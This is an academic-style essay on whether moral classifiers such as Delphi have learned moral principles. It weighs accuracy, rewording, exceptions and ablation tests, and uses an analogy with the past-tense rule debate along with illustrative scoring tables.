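A contributory principle predicts the direction in which a consideration shifts a verdict. Suppose that killing a bear scores −3, saving a child +4 and pleasing a child +1, and that an act is acceptable if its total is above zero. Killing a bear is then wrong, killing it to save a child is acceptable (+1), and killing it to please a child is still wrong (−2). Delphi gave these three verdicts. The scores are invented, but they show that the verdicts fit a small set of principles that nobody wrote into the network.

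A moral classifier can correctly identify whether each consideration counts for or against an act and still badly misjudge how much it matters. Delphi called "performing genocide" wrong but answered "okay" when "if it creates jobs" was added. Creating jobs normally counts in favour of an act, but it can't outweigh genocide. Jiang and colleagues suggest that Delphi makes such mistakes when an innocent clause usually accompanies good actions. That could mean that Delphi has a contributory principle about jobs but gives it far too much weight, or that it simply responds to pleasant phrases.

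Some pairs of examples count against the simplest version of the second explanation. Delphi accepted speaking loudly in a library "because it's on fire" but called it rude "because you lied to others that the library is on fire". It accepted skipping work when you are sick, but not when you pretend to be sick. If "on fire" or "sick" settled the verdict regardless of the other words, the verdicts in each pair would not differ. But the condemned versions also contain "lied" and "pretend", so a network that added up the effects of individual words could still produce all four verdicts.

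The lawn example raises a different difficulty. Living in the middle of nowhere removes the reason against mowing at night, because no neighbour can hear, but it isn't a reason to mow. In Guarini's terms, it switches off a contribution instead of outweighing it. A network that treated the clause as a small point in favour of any act would give the same verdict on the lawn, so one correct answer doesn't show which of these a network has learned.

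Delphi learned to handle added clauses from training examples that had them. Jiang and colleagues trained a smaller network only on short situations such as "speaking", leaving out any that contained words like "if" or "with". The short situations made up about 7 per cent of the training set, and the network reached 87.1 per cent accuracy. Another copy, trained on a random 1 per cent of the set that included situations such as "speaking loudly in a library", reached 89.7 per cent with a seventh as many examples. Lake and Baroni's later work on invented languages also found that practice in recombining parts helps. But the random sample didn't exclude any particular kind of clause, so this experiment doesn't show how the network would handle a kind of reason absent from its training data.

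When Delphi had not been trained on an exception, it often gave the usual verdict. It labeled eating with your left hand as normal, even when "in India" or "in Sri Lanka" was added, although people there consider it unclean. Like a child's "goed" for "went", the error shows that there is a general pattern but not whether one mechanism produces it.

Delphi also had trouble with broken laws. In a passage quoted in Discover Magazine's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas*, the Delphi researchers say that being in a hurry should never excuse running a red light. Discover adds that an emergency might excuse it, as hungry children might excuse stealing. A classifier therefore has to learn which reasons can justify breaking the rule, since it can't rely on whether a reason is given.

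In *When to Make Exceptions* (2022), Zhijing Jin and colleagues introduced MoralExceptQA, a set of cases about when people think it is permissible to break a rule, to examine language models as accounts of human moral judgement. These cases are more informative than ordinary violations. If every queue-jumper in a test acts wrongly, a system can get full marks by condemning all queue-jumping. That shortcut fails when some queue-jumpers have a good excuse and others a bad one. A system that succeeded on such cases would still be showing rule-like behaviour, but fewer possible rules would fit it.

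### Description or instruction?

Delphi's public website received more than four million questions. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, people soon found ways to make Delphi produce racist, sexist and pro-genocidal answers, and its developers added first a disclaimer and then terms that visitors had to accept.

In *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), Zeerak Talat and colleagues objected to having machines compute moral judgements from text at all, using Delphi as their main example. Jiang and colleagues had called Delphi a model of descriptive ethics, which reports what people believe. Talat and colleagues replied that it was "an inconsistent model of normative ethics", because it tells users what is right or wrong. They also warned researchers not to assume that future technology must depend on automated moral judgements in which people have no part.

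Jiang and colleagues answered in the revised preprint that one can report common moral beliefs without endorsing them. Their example was the World Values Survey, which has collected moral opinions from thousands of people since 1981 without telling anyone what to think. They accepted that they had evaluated Delphi by standards of their own, such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In 2025 they also answered the charge that moral disagreement makes the project hopeless, citing research in law, anthropology and psychology that finds important similarities between societies. They said that Delphi was not ready to serve as an authority on how to act.

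The comparison with a survey only partly works. A survey shows how many people in each country gave each answer, while Delphi gives a single verdict such as "it's wrong", without showing whose opinion it is or how many people disagree. Talat and colleagues seem right that users will often read this as a moral judgement, whatever the designers intend.

That dispute doesn't affect whether Delphi has a principle. A network could have one mechanism that condemns every broken promise, whether we describe its output as a moral verdict or as a prediction of what Americans would say. Delphi's inconsistency is more relevant, because a single mechanism should treat similar cases alike. Some of it might come from the training data, since the workers didn't all agree, but other cases are hard to explain that way.

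Jiang and colleagues base their approach on a procedure that the philosopher John Rawls proposed in 1951. Rawls wanted to collect many people's judgements of particular cases and have a theorist formulate the patterns in those judgements as general principles, which the theorist could then apply to new cases. Delphi goes from old judgements to new ones without producing any principle that a person could read and check.

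### When the labels come from a theory

In some tests, researchers try to supply the principle in advance. In *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues introduced ETHICS, a dataset with five categories. Four are justice (impartiality and what people deserve), deontology (obligations), virtue (character traits such as truthfulness) and utilitarianism (well-being). The fifth, commonsense morality, contains everyday stories that don't depend on any one theory.

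In the first three categories, the items come in groups of four or five whose members differ by small edits, much like minimal pairs (two test items that differ in only one relevant feature). A system gets credit only if it answers every item in a group correctly. Someone guessing on four yes/no items would get all four right about 6 per cent of the time. A system that was right on 84 per cent of single items, with errors spread at random, would get only about half the groups of four fully right.

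Each category also has a harder test set. Jiang and colleagues trained Delphi and the original T5-11B on 100 examples from each category. The table gives the percentage correct.

| Category | Delphi, regular | Delphi, harder | T5-11B, regular | T5-11B, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justice | 55.6 | 43.3 | 33.9 | 21.1 |
| Deontology | 49.6 | 31.0 | 16.9 | 11.0 |
| Virtue | 29.5 | 18.2 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
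| Utilitarianism | 84.9 | 76.0 | 82.8 | 70.4 |
| Commonsense | 81.0 | 69.0 | 69.9 | 55.4 |

Delphi's earlier training clearly helped, especially with obligations and character, so the network must have learned something from everyday verdicts that it could reuse in a different task. Only the commonsense result is doubtful, because Delphi had already trained on short stories from that category. But every score fell on the harder items, and the deontology score fell by more than a third. What Delphi had learned about obligations therefore did not work equally well on all the deontology items.

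A higher score would be limited evidence that a system had learned a moral principle. Someone who writes an item to illustrate a principle makes sure that the label fits it, so any system that gets the label right will give an answer that fits the principle. The same limit applied to Pinker and Prince's question about why a network has the wiring it has, once training set the weights.

An item's wording may also give clues to its label. One ETHICS item in Delphi's training set reads "I used the food with permission", with the label "good". A system could learn a principle about other people's property from items like this, or it could learn that "with permission" goes with "good". Groups of similar items make some clues useless, but not this one, because permission may be what differs between the items. To tell which the system learned, we would need cases in which the owner agreed but the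 word "permission" doesn't appear, or in which someone had permission from a person with no right to give it.

A task can also be named after a moral theory without testing much of it. *JETHICS* (2025), a Japanese dataset with a similar design, defines utilitarianism as the view that an act is right if and only if it maximises overall well-being, but its utilitarian task assesses whether a model can judge human well-being. The utilitarian task in ETHICS similarly requires a system to rank two scenarios by how pleasant they are. Knowing that a holiday is more pleasant than a toothache is as useful to someone who rejects utilitarianism as it is to a utilitarian. T5-11B, which had no special moral training, came within about two points of Delphi on the regular items of the ETHICS task.

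The choice of clear cases creates another limit. Hendrycks and colleagues avoided divisive subjects such as mercy killing in their stories, and *JETHICS* leaves out examples on which its evaluators split. This makes the labels more reliable, but it also removes many of the cases in which moral considerations conflict, where an absolute principle and a contributory one give different verdicts. If a dataset contains only thefts that nearly everyone condemns, it fits equally well with the claim that theft is always wrong and the claim that theft merely counts against an act.

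A high score on ETHICS is evidence of rule-like behaviour, and the grouped items provide the best evidence. The score does not show which principle the behaviour fits, and it cannot show that one mechanism produces the answers.

### The same act in other words

A principle about cruelty should give the same verdict however we describe the cruelty. Delphi labelled torturing a cat "in secret" cruel and torturing it "behind other people" bad, but labelled doing so "if others don't see it" acceptable. It labelled practising the drums acceptable at noon and at 12.15 but rude at 12.30. It labelled killing a bear or a cute bear wrong, but the verdict changed for an ugly bear.

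A threshold isn't always a mistake, since anyone who thinks spending can become wasteful has to draw a line somewhere. According to Carnegie Council, Delphi found it reasonable to spend $15 on Christmas presents for one's children, okay to spend $15,000 or $15 million, and wasteful to spend $15 billion. These verdicts at least run in a sensible order, though the line is in a strange place. Delphi's verdicts on drumming are harder to defend, because it's difficult to think of anything that makes drumming at 12.30 ruder than drumming at 12.15.

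Jiang and colleagues give these as examples, not as a rate, so we can't infer from them how often rewording changed Delphi's verdicts. The examples still matter because the training included many grammatical variations meant to prevent this kind of error, and the cat's suffering is the same in all three descriptions. Either the network had no single mechanism for cruelty, or it had one that a few irrelevant words could override. We can't tell which from the verdicts alone, but either way we would have little reason to rely on the principle.

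A more systematic test changed only the group named in each statement. Jiang and colleagues took 38 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, such as one saying that a group has the right to equal pay, and combined each with 213 groups to make 8,094 statements. Delphi failed to affirm the right in 1.3 per cent of them. The failure rate was about 6 per cent for groups defined by wealth or class, including poor and homeless people, and zero for groups defined by gender or sexual orientation.

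A rule that everyone has these rights contains a variable that any group can fill, just as "add -ed" applies to any stem. Delphi came close to behaving as if it had such a rule. But a system that agreed with almost any sentence giving people a right would also do well, so the low overall failure rate is weak evidence that Delphi had the rule. The uneven failures are more informative because they show that the group's identity affected the answer when it should not have.

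When Jiang and colleagues changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the failures fell to 0.2 per cent. This rewording changed the question, because someone may say that poor people lack a right they ought to have. The improvement therefore counts in Delphi's favour, and it shows why anyone testing the effect of rewording must first establish that the meaning stayed the same.

### Principles accepted and principles applied

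Delphi could respond to both general moral statements and particular acts, but its general verdicts did not always predict its particular ones. It judged genocide wrong but accepted genocide that creates jobs. It judged killing a bear wrong whether or not the bear was described as cute, but not when the bear was described as ugly.

Many people also profess principles that they don't follow, as Guarini pointed out. Delphi differs in that its yes/no answers and free-form verdicts both came from training on the same rules of thumb. Where they agree, the shared training may be the reason, and the network needn't be deriving its verdicts from the statements it affirms. Delphi's 98 per cent accuracy on the yes/no examples therefore shows which principles it would endorse, but not whether it uses them.

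Jiang and colleagues later built a version in which written principles do affect the verdict. Delphi-Hybrid takes a situation and collects several judgements about it. Some are Delphi's own verdicts on the situation, on paraphrases of it and on its parts. Others come from symbolic rules based on ten principles by the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill". The system then looks for judgements that conflict and chooses which to keep by maximising

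Σ w_i x_i + Σ x_ij, where x_ij ≤ 2 − x_i − x_j.

Here x_i is 1 if the system keeps judgement *i* and 0 if it drops it, and w_i is that judgement's weight. The second sum covers the conflicting pairs, and x_ij can be 1 only if the system doesn't keep both members of the pair. Delphi's verdicts on the original situation and its paraphrases each have a weight of 3. The symbolic rules and Delphi's verdicts on the parts each have a weight of 1. The kept judgements then decide the verdict by majority vote.

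The 2025 article illustrates this with "mass genocide for greater good", which Delphi classified as neutral. Delphi classified two paraphrases, and "mass genocide" on its own, as negative. In a simplified version, suppose we add the rule "do not kill", also negative, and assume that the neutral verdict conflicts with each of the other four judgements. Keeping all five scores 3 + 3 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 11. Dropping the neutral one loses 3 but adds 1 for each of the four conflicts avoided, for a total of 12. The system therefore drops it, and the other four give a negative verdict.

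This raised accuracy by 3.7 points on difficult questions from visitors to the website, and lowered it by 2.0 points on a sample from the Norm Bank. Delphi-Hybrid's designers wrote explicit rules into the program, which applies them, but each rule is only one of several inputs to its judgement. The program also depends on another neural network to list the likely implications of an event, and uses that list to work out whether the event involves killing. The written principle therefore has little effect until something else has recognised the feature it mentions, as Guarini's critics might have predicted.

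The improvement also shows that the original Delphi's separate verdicts on paraphrases and parts contained enough information to correct some of its errors. It had therefore learned more about genocide than its answer to one phrasing suggested. If it had used a single mechanism for all of these descriptions, there would have been less to correct.

### Wrongness as a direction

Neither accuracy nor consistency can establish that a network has a realised principle. Jiang and colleagues treat Delphi's workings as opaque, and Delphi-Hybrid makes the steps added around the network easier to interpret, but not the network itself.

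*Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Value in Large Language Models* (2024) treats commonsense morality, deontology, toxicity and harmfulness as "value concepts", and examines whether they are consistent, transferable and controllable across languages. Its commonsense morality examples include a pair of contrasting sentences, one about exposing the truth about an employee and one about covering it up. With enough such pairs, a researcher could look for a direction in a model's internal states that separates acceptable from unacceptable acts, as Kim and Lee did for words that begin with a vowel sound.

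As with any probe, finding such a direction would not be enough. It might track the difference in wording between "exposed" and "covered up" rather than honesty, and the model might not use it. Better evidence would be a direction fitted to pairs about lying that also separated acts of theft or cruelty from acceptable ones. If moving the model's state along that direction also changed its verdicts on those acts, the model would have an internal feature that drives moral verdicts across topics.

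Even that feature would be only a last step common to every condemnation, something like "this is wrong", rather than a moral principle. It would be too broad, like the procedure that "walk" and "go" shared in the 1986 network, because a system could store a separate link to it from each act. A principle against breaking promises would need a narrower mechanism that responds to broken promises of every kind, however the text describes them, and pushes the verdict towards "wrong".

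If the same internal feature responded to a broken promise in English and in Chinese, it could not be reacting just to the English word "promised". It might still be reacting to that word and its translations, in which case it would miss the many stories where someone breaks a promise but the word never appears.

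## Which tests carry over to moral classifiers

Only some of the tests from the past-tense debate can reveal a mechanism in a moral classifier that responds to every kind of broken promise. The debate conflated whether a model learns and answers as people do with whether a system contains a rule.

Pinker and Prince were asking how people learn. Errors like "goed" and ratings of invented verbs are good evidence about that, but much weaker evidence about whether a system contains a rule. A program that adds "-ed" to every verb contains a rule, but it is a poor model of a child because it never produces "went".

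Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, put short irrelevant stories, such as one about a foul smell, before clear moral choices. The effect was worst in a small version of Llama, where unpleasant stories lowered the probability of the choice that followed the moral rule by over 30 per cent on average. This result makes the model look more human, because some experiments suggest that smells and noise affect how helpful people are, but it also makes it less likely that a stable principle produced the model's choices.

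Tests of resemblance to people carry over to a moral classifier only if its designers offer it as a model of people. Delphi's designers say it predicts Americans' judgements, so they have a reason to compare it with human ratings. But a close match would show only that its predictions are accurate.

### Six tests and their moral versions

Six other tests bear on whether a system has a rule.

| Test | With verbs | With promises |
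|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar cases | "Ricked" from the invented verb "rick" | A broken promise in a setting absent from training |
| Similar cases, different answers | "Ring/rang" and "wring/wrung" | "She said she would come" and "she said she might come" |
| Recombined parts | "Jump twice" after "jump" and "walk twice" | A familiar promise with a familiar excuse, never paired in training |
| Exceptions | "Went" | A promise that someone made under threat |
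| Loss after ablation | Losing "walked" but keeping "took" | Ignoring broken promises but still condemning theft |
| Structure supplied in advance | A sound code that favours word endings | An input or label that already identifies the broken promise |

### Unfamiliar promises

A classifier passes the test of unfamiliar cases if a broken promise counts against an act about as much in a strange setting as in a familiar one. Strange settings are hard to find for a language model because its training text covers nearly every ordinary kind of promise, but an experimenter can follow Berko and invent one. Suppose that people on an imaginary island tie a blue thread to a neighbour's gate to commit themselves to helping with the harvest. Someone ties the thread and then stays away. The story doesn't contain the word "promise", so a system that only reacts to that word should miss the offence.

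A system might fail this test because it misunderstood the story, so the experimenter should also ask it whether the islander had agreed to help. Prasada and Pinker made a similar check when they tested whether their network could copy strange verbs. If the system answers correctly but ignores the commitment in its verdict, the problem lies in its moral judgment. A system could also pass by condemning anyone who fails to help a neighbour. A second version of the story, in which the thread is only a decoration, would expose that shortcut.

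### One word, a different verdict

An ordinary test set often has the same gaps as the training data, so a system can do well on it by using a shortcut. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, proposed that experts make small edits to test items, usually ones that change the right answer. An item and its edited versions form a contrast set, and a system gets credit only if it answers all of them correctly, as with the groups of items in ETHICS.

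One of their tests used a parser, a program that analyses sentence structure. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase beginning with "with" belongs to "talks". In "They demanded talks with great urgency", it belongs to "demanded". The parser got 46.0 per cent of the edited sentences right, but it got both versions right in only 17.3 per cent of the sets. It usually produced the same analysis for the same opening words, whatever phrase followed. In a test with film reviews, a language model's accuracy fell from 93.8 per cent on the originals to 84.2 per cent on the edited versions, while people scored 94.3 and 93.9 per cent, so the edits had not simply made the items harder.

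For promises, the edit might change "she said she would come" to "she said she might come". But "would" could then become a clue itself, as "with permission" could in ETHICS. The set therefore also needs stories in which people say "I promise" and keep their word, and others in which they break a commitment they made with a nod. Gardner and colleagues point out that contrast sets can reveal a failure, but even a perfect score can't confirm success, because nobody can write out every similar case.

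The question can also contain a clue. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, examined internal features that seemed to distinguish moral prompts from neutral ones. Most of these features responded to the word "morally" at the end of the prompt. When "is morally" followed a phrase about a harvest after steady rain, they were almost as active as they were for phrases about someone's conduct.

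The reverse test changes the wording and keeps the moral facts. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) tested four language models on 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum. Trivial edits, such as changing the time of day, changed 7.5 per cent of the verdicts. That is no more than we should expect by chance, because the models changed 4 to 13 per cent of their verdicts when they judged the same text again. Retelling the story from another point of view changed 24.3 per cent, which is more than chance can explain.

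A retelling may give a reader a reason to judge differently, though, since people tend to tell their own stories in a flattering way. To test a principle about promises, we should compare how much the broken promise changes the score in each telling. If it lowers an act's score by 2 in the first-person version, it should lower the score by about 2 in the third-person version, even if the retelling shifts the scores both with and without the broken promise.

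Asking a model which features matter cannot replace these tests. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 cases, with and without irrelevant material, some of it taken from Shaw and colleagues. The length of the lists often changed, but their meaning stayed much the same, according to an automatic comparison. A system that gave the same vague list for every case would do equally well on that comparison. And since similar distractors shifted the choices in Shaw and colleagues' experiment, a model might list the right features while something else influences its verdict.

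### Excuses in new combinations

To test recombination, an experimenter would leave one pairing out of the training data. The examples might include many broken promises and many people excused from work because of illness, but no broken promises excused because of illness. If the classifier then excuses a sick person who misses a lunch she had promised to attend, it can't have memorized that answer. This test requires control over the training data, which outside researchers rarely have for large language models.

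Moral answers are also harder to score than responses to "jump twice", where the two words determine the right response. Illness may excuse missing a lunch but not failing to send a message. The philosopher Väyrynen notes in *Moral Generalism and Moral Particularism* that moral considerations may not simply add up. A system that gives a wrong answer might have identified the right considerations but misjudged how they interact.

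Moral exceptions need a similar test. A promise made under duress or because of fraud may give no reason to keep it. Suppose a classifier has learned from examples that threats cancel promises. If it also treats fraud as cancelling them, without having been trained on such cases, it has found something that the two exceptions share. But it may have learned only that the word "threatened" makes any act more acceptable. To check, we could add a threat unrelated to the promise, such as one the person's landlord made a year earlier.

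### What disappears with the mechanism

*Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) calls for interventions with matched non-moral controls to find out which internal features produce a model's verdicts. In the moral version of an ablation test, disabling one part of the classifier should stop it from counting broken promises against an act, regardless of the setting. The classifier should still condemn theft and cruelty and be able to tell whether someone broke a promise.

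Liga and colleagues show why the controls matter. They wrote moral pairs of short phrases, such as "Comforting a crying child at the playground" and "Mocking a crying child at the playground", and non-moral pairs that differed in prudence, manners, taste or the quality of evidence. Five people who did not know the intended categories rated the pairs, and 227 pairs passed. In each of 14 language models, Liga and colleagues then disabled ten attention heads that an earlier search had picked out as moral. This removed a median of 23 per cent of the score difference between the better and worse phrases in the moral pairs, compared with about 1 per cent for ten random heads. It also removed 28 per cent of the difference for the non-moral pairs, so the heads seem to belong to a general mechanism for judging things good or bad, which is far too broad to be a principle about promises. Without the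 non-moral pairs, the heads would have looked like a mechanism for moral judgement.

Closer controls can rule out other explanations. Liga and colleagues also wrote "twins", such as driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt and driving off without fastening your own. Disabling neurons that had seemed specific to moral pairs weakened the verdicts on both twins about equally, so the neurons apparently responded to the danger more than to who was at risk. For promises, one twin could describe a woman who told her friend she would go running and didn't, and the other a woman who had told only herself. A part of the model that mattered equally in both cases might respond to any abandoned plan.

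These results come from models with 1 to 14 billion weights completing short phrases, and they measure changes in score rather than reversed verdicts. Liga and colleagues did not look for a mechanism specific to promises, so their results don't rule one out.

### What the designer supplied

If one input unit means "breaks a promise", a single weight from it could be a realised rule. But, as with Guarini's phrases, whoever coded the cases had already recognised the broken promises. The strongest result would come from a system that learned from plain descriptions of whole situations, with verdicts from people who did not have the principle in mind.

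Plain descriptions can still imply the verdict. Väyrynen observes that if "murder" means wrongful killing, even a particularist can accept that murder is always wrong, because the statement is trivial. "She betrayed her friend" has a similar problem because "betrayed" already implies that she did wrong. A test of the principle about promises should describe what she told her friend and what she then did.

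### Three classifiers and two broken promises

These tests can distinguish between three invented classifiers that each get 92 per cent of an ordinary test set right. Each classifier adds up a score for an act and calls the act acceptable if the score is above zero. Every act below starts at +1 because it does someone a little good.

- The shared-weight classifier has one part that detects broken promises of any kind and takes away 2.
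- The stored-case classifier finds the remembered case most like the new one. If that case involved a broken promise, it takes away 2 times the similarity, which runs from 0 to 1.
- The many-rules classifier has a separate rule for each setting in its training data, such as meals with friends, and each takes away 2. A weaker rule takes away 1.5 if no other rule applies. Each rule has its own way of detecting a broken promise.

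In the near pair, a woman stays at home to rest after telling a friend that she "might" or "would" come to lunch. The training data included many missed lunches. In the far pair, a climber agrees to carry a stranger's note "as far as the hut" or "as far as the valley", then leaves it in the hut to lighten her pack. The training data included nothing like this. For the stored-case classifier, the missed lunch has a similarity of 0.9 to its closest broken promise, while the abandoned note has a similarity of only 0.3 to its own.

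For the last two rows of the table, an experimenter disables the part of each classifier that did most to condemn the missed lunch.

| Case | Shared weight | Stored cases | Many rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunch, "might" | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Lunch, "would" | −1 | −0.8 | −1 |
| Note, "hut" | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Note, "valley" | −1 | +0.4 | −0.5 |
| Lunch, "would", after disabling | +1 | −0.4 | −0.5 |
| Note, "valley", after disabling | +1 | +0.4 | −0.5 |

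All three classifiers get the near pair right, so it doesn't distinguish them. On the far pair, the stored-case classifier wrongly accepts the broken promise, because 1 − 2 × 0.3 is above zero. The other two still give the same verdicts as each other. Their scores for the note differ, but this doesn't reliably tell them apart, because the shared-weight classifier would also score −0.5 if it were only 75 per cent sure that the climber had broken a promise and subtracted 75 per cent of its usual 2.

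The intervention distinguishes the two classifiers. With its one detector disabled, the shared-weight classifier accepts both broken promises. When the many-rules classifier loses its rule for meals, the weaker rule takes over and the classifier still condemns the missed lunch. An experimenter who stopped there might wrongly conclude that the rule for meals had never mattered. If the experimenter then restores that rule and disables the weaker one instead, the classifier accepts the abandoned note but still condemns the missed lunch, so no single part was at work in both cases.

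The far pair would not detect every classifier that relies on stored cases. If the closest case counted in full however distant it was, the note would score −1, as it does with the shared weight. Analogical models handled "ploamph" in much the same way. The experimenter could detect this classifier only by deleting the stored case behind one verdict and checking that other verdicts do not change.

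### Outweighing a promise and cancelling it

A contributory principle creates another difficulty, because a broken promise can count against an act without changing the verdict. Suppose the shared-weight classifier adds 5 if the woman misses lunch to save a life, and that it ignores promises made under threat.

| | Ordinary case | She saves a life | Her friend threatened her |
|---|---|---|---|
| No promise | +1 | +6 | +1 |
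| Broken promise | −1 | +4 | +1 |

The verdicts in the last two columns are all "acceptable", but the promise still subtracts 2 when she saves a life and subtracts nothing when her friend threatened her. An experimenter needs all four versions, with and without the promise and with and without the special circumstance, to tell whether the circumstance outweighs the promise or cancels it.

The choice of scale matters too. Many classifiers report a probability, usually calculated from a score s as 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Breaking the promise lowers the score by 2 in both cases, but it lowers the probability of "acceptable" from 73 to 27 per cent in the ordinary case and only from 99.8 to 98.2 per cent when she saves a life. Someone who looked only at the probabilities might conclude that the promise had almost stopped counting in the second case, and take this as evidence for holism.

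### Where verbs and morals differ

English speakers agree that the past tense of "walk" is "walked", but van Nuenen and Sachdeva say that correctness is "undefined" for moral verdicts. This is a bigger problem for accuracy scores than for the tests of a realised rule. We can measure whether broken promises lower a classifier's score for an act by a steady amount without agreeing that they should. A classifier could even have a realised rule that broken promises count in favour of an act.

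Moral disagreement is a problem again when experimenters choose edits that should make no difference, because the choice itself requires a moral judgement. Shaw and colleagues had to make such a judgement before they could run their test. They sensibly left out stories about events such as a death in the family, because these might excuse someone from their usual duties.

The "-ed" rule applies to regular verbs however they sound, and the sound affects only how the ending is pronounced, so a past-tense model succeeds if it treats all regular verbs alike. A moral classifier that subtracted 2 from an action's score for every broken promise, even one extorted by a kidnapper, would implement a very clean rule but judge poorly. We therefore have to decide which promises the principle covers before we test whether a classifier has learned it.

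Philosophers disagree about how to do that. Some say that your reason to keep a promise is that you made it, and that the absence of threats is a background condition. Others say the full reason is that you made an informed promise without coercion. Both descriptions fit the scores in the last table, and Väyrynen thinks that examples alone cannot settle the dispute. An intervention might show whether one part of a network responds to any promise and another cancels that response when the promise is invalid, or whether a single part responds only to valid promises. Neither result would show which account of reasons is correct, because it would only be a fact about the network.

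Moral exceptions also have explanations, unlike "went", which a speaker has to memorise. Väyrynen describes a proposal on which one deeper fact explains both a principle and its exceptions. If inequality is bad because it is unfair, then it may not be bad when people are worse off through their own choices. Similarly, breaking a promise might be wrong because it lets down someone who was entitled to rely on it, and a kidnapper is not entitled to rely on a promise made by a victim. A network that had learned this explanation could use one mechanism to handle promises obtained by threats or fraud, as well as exceptions nobody had listed. It might fail a strict test for "breaking a promise counts against an act" because it had learned a better principle.

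Good moral judgement might also work by resemblance. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on particularism, Dancy appeals to a theory on which people learn the word "bird" from typical features, such as flying and having feathers. They can still recognise a penguin because it has enough of these features, although no single feature is common to all birds. If "right" works in the same way, a classifier that compares new acts with typical ones could judge well without any moral principles. The invented stored-case classifier judges the climber badly because it misses more distant resemblances. Even someone who thinks that morality needs no principles would count this as a fault.

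The last difference is that children learn to say "walked" without reading a rule, while language models are trained on many statements that people should keep their promises. Their training data may also include philosophers' lists of exceptions and the items in published moral tests. As with Delphi's yes/no answers, a model's ability to state the principle is therefore weak evidence that it uses the principle.

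A model that writes out its reasoning might use a stated rule to reach its verdict. For example, it could write that breaking a promise counts against an act, then take that sentence as input when producing the verdict. An experimenter could test this by changing the sentence to "broken promises don't matter". If the verdict changes, the written principle was probably affecting it, although the model might just be following the latest instruction. If the verdict stays the same, the sentence may have only explained the verdict without affecting it, and we would have to look for the principle in the model's internals.
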